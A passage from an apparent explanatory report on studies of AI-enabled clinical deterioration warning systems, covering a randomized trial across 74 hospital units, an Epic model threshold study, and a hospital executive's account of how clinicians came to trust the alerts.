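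Other studies with stronger designs also found benefits from early warnings. NEJM Journal Watch describes a trial that randomly assigned 74 hospital units to work with or without a different warning system. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% with the system and 0.95% without it, or about one fewer death per 250 patients. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* examined the Epic model by comparing patients on either side of its alert threshold, who should be similar in other ways. The intervention was associated with a lower risk of patients needing more intensive care.

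These studies measured what happened to patients, not whether staff trusted the alerts. The increase in calls at RWJBarnabas shows that response teams acted on the alerts, but there is no sign that they had distrusted an earlier version. The nearest thing to evidence about trust comes from Andy Anderson, the group's chief medical officer, who told Becker's Hospital Review that training and early results helped persuade clinicians to accept the tool. Anderson has an interest in the tool's success, but his explanation is plausible. To persuade its engineers in the same way, an on-call team would need a record of outages that the agent had shortened.
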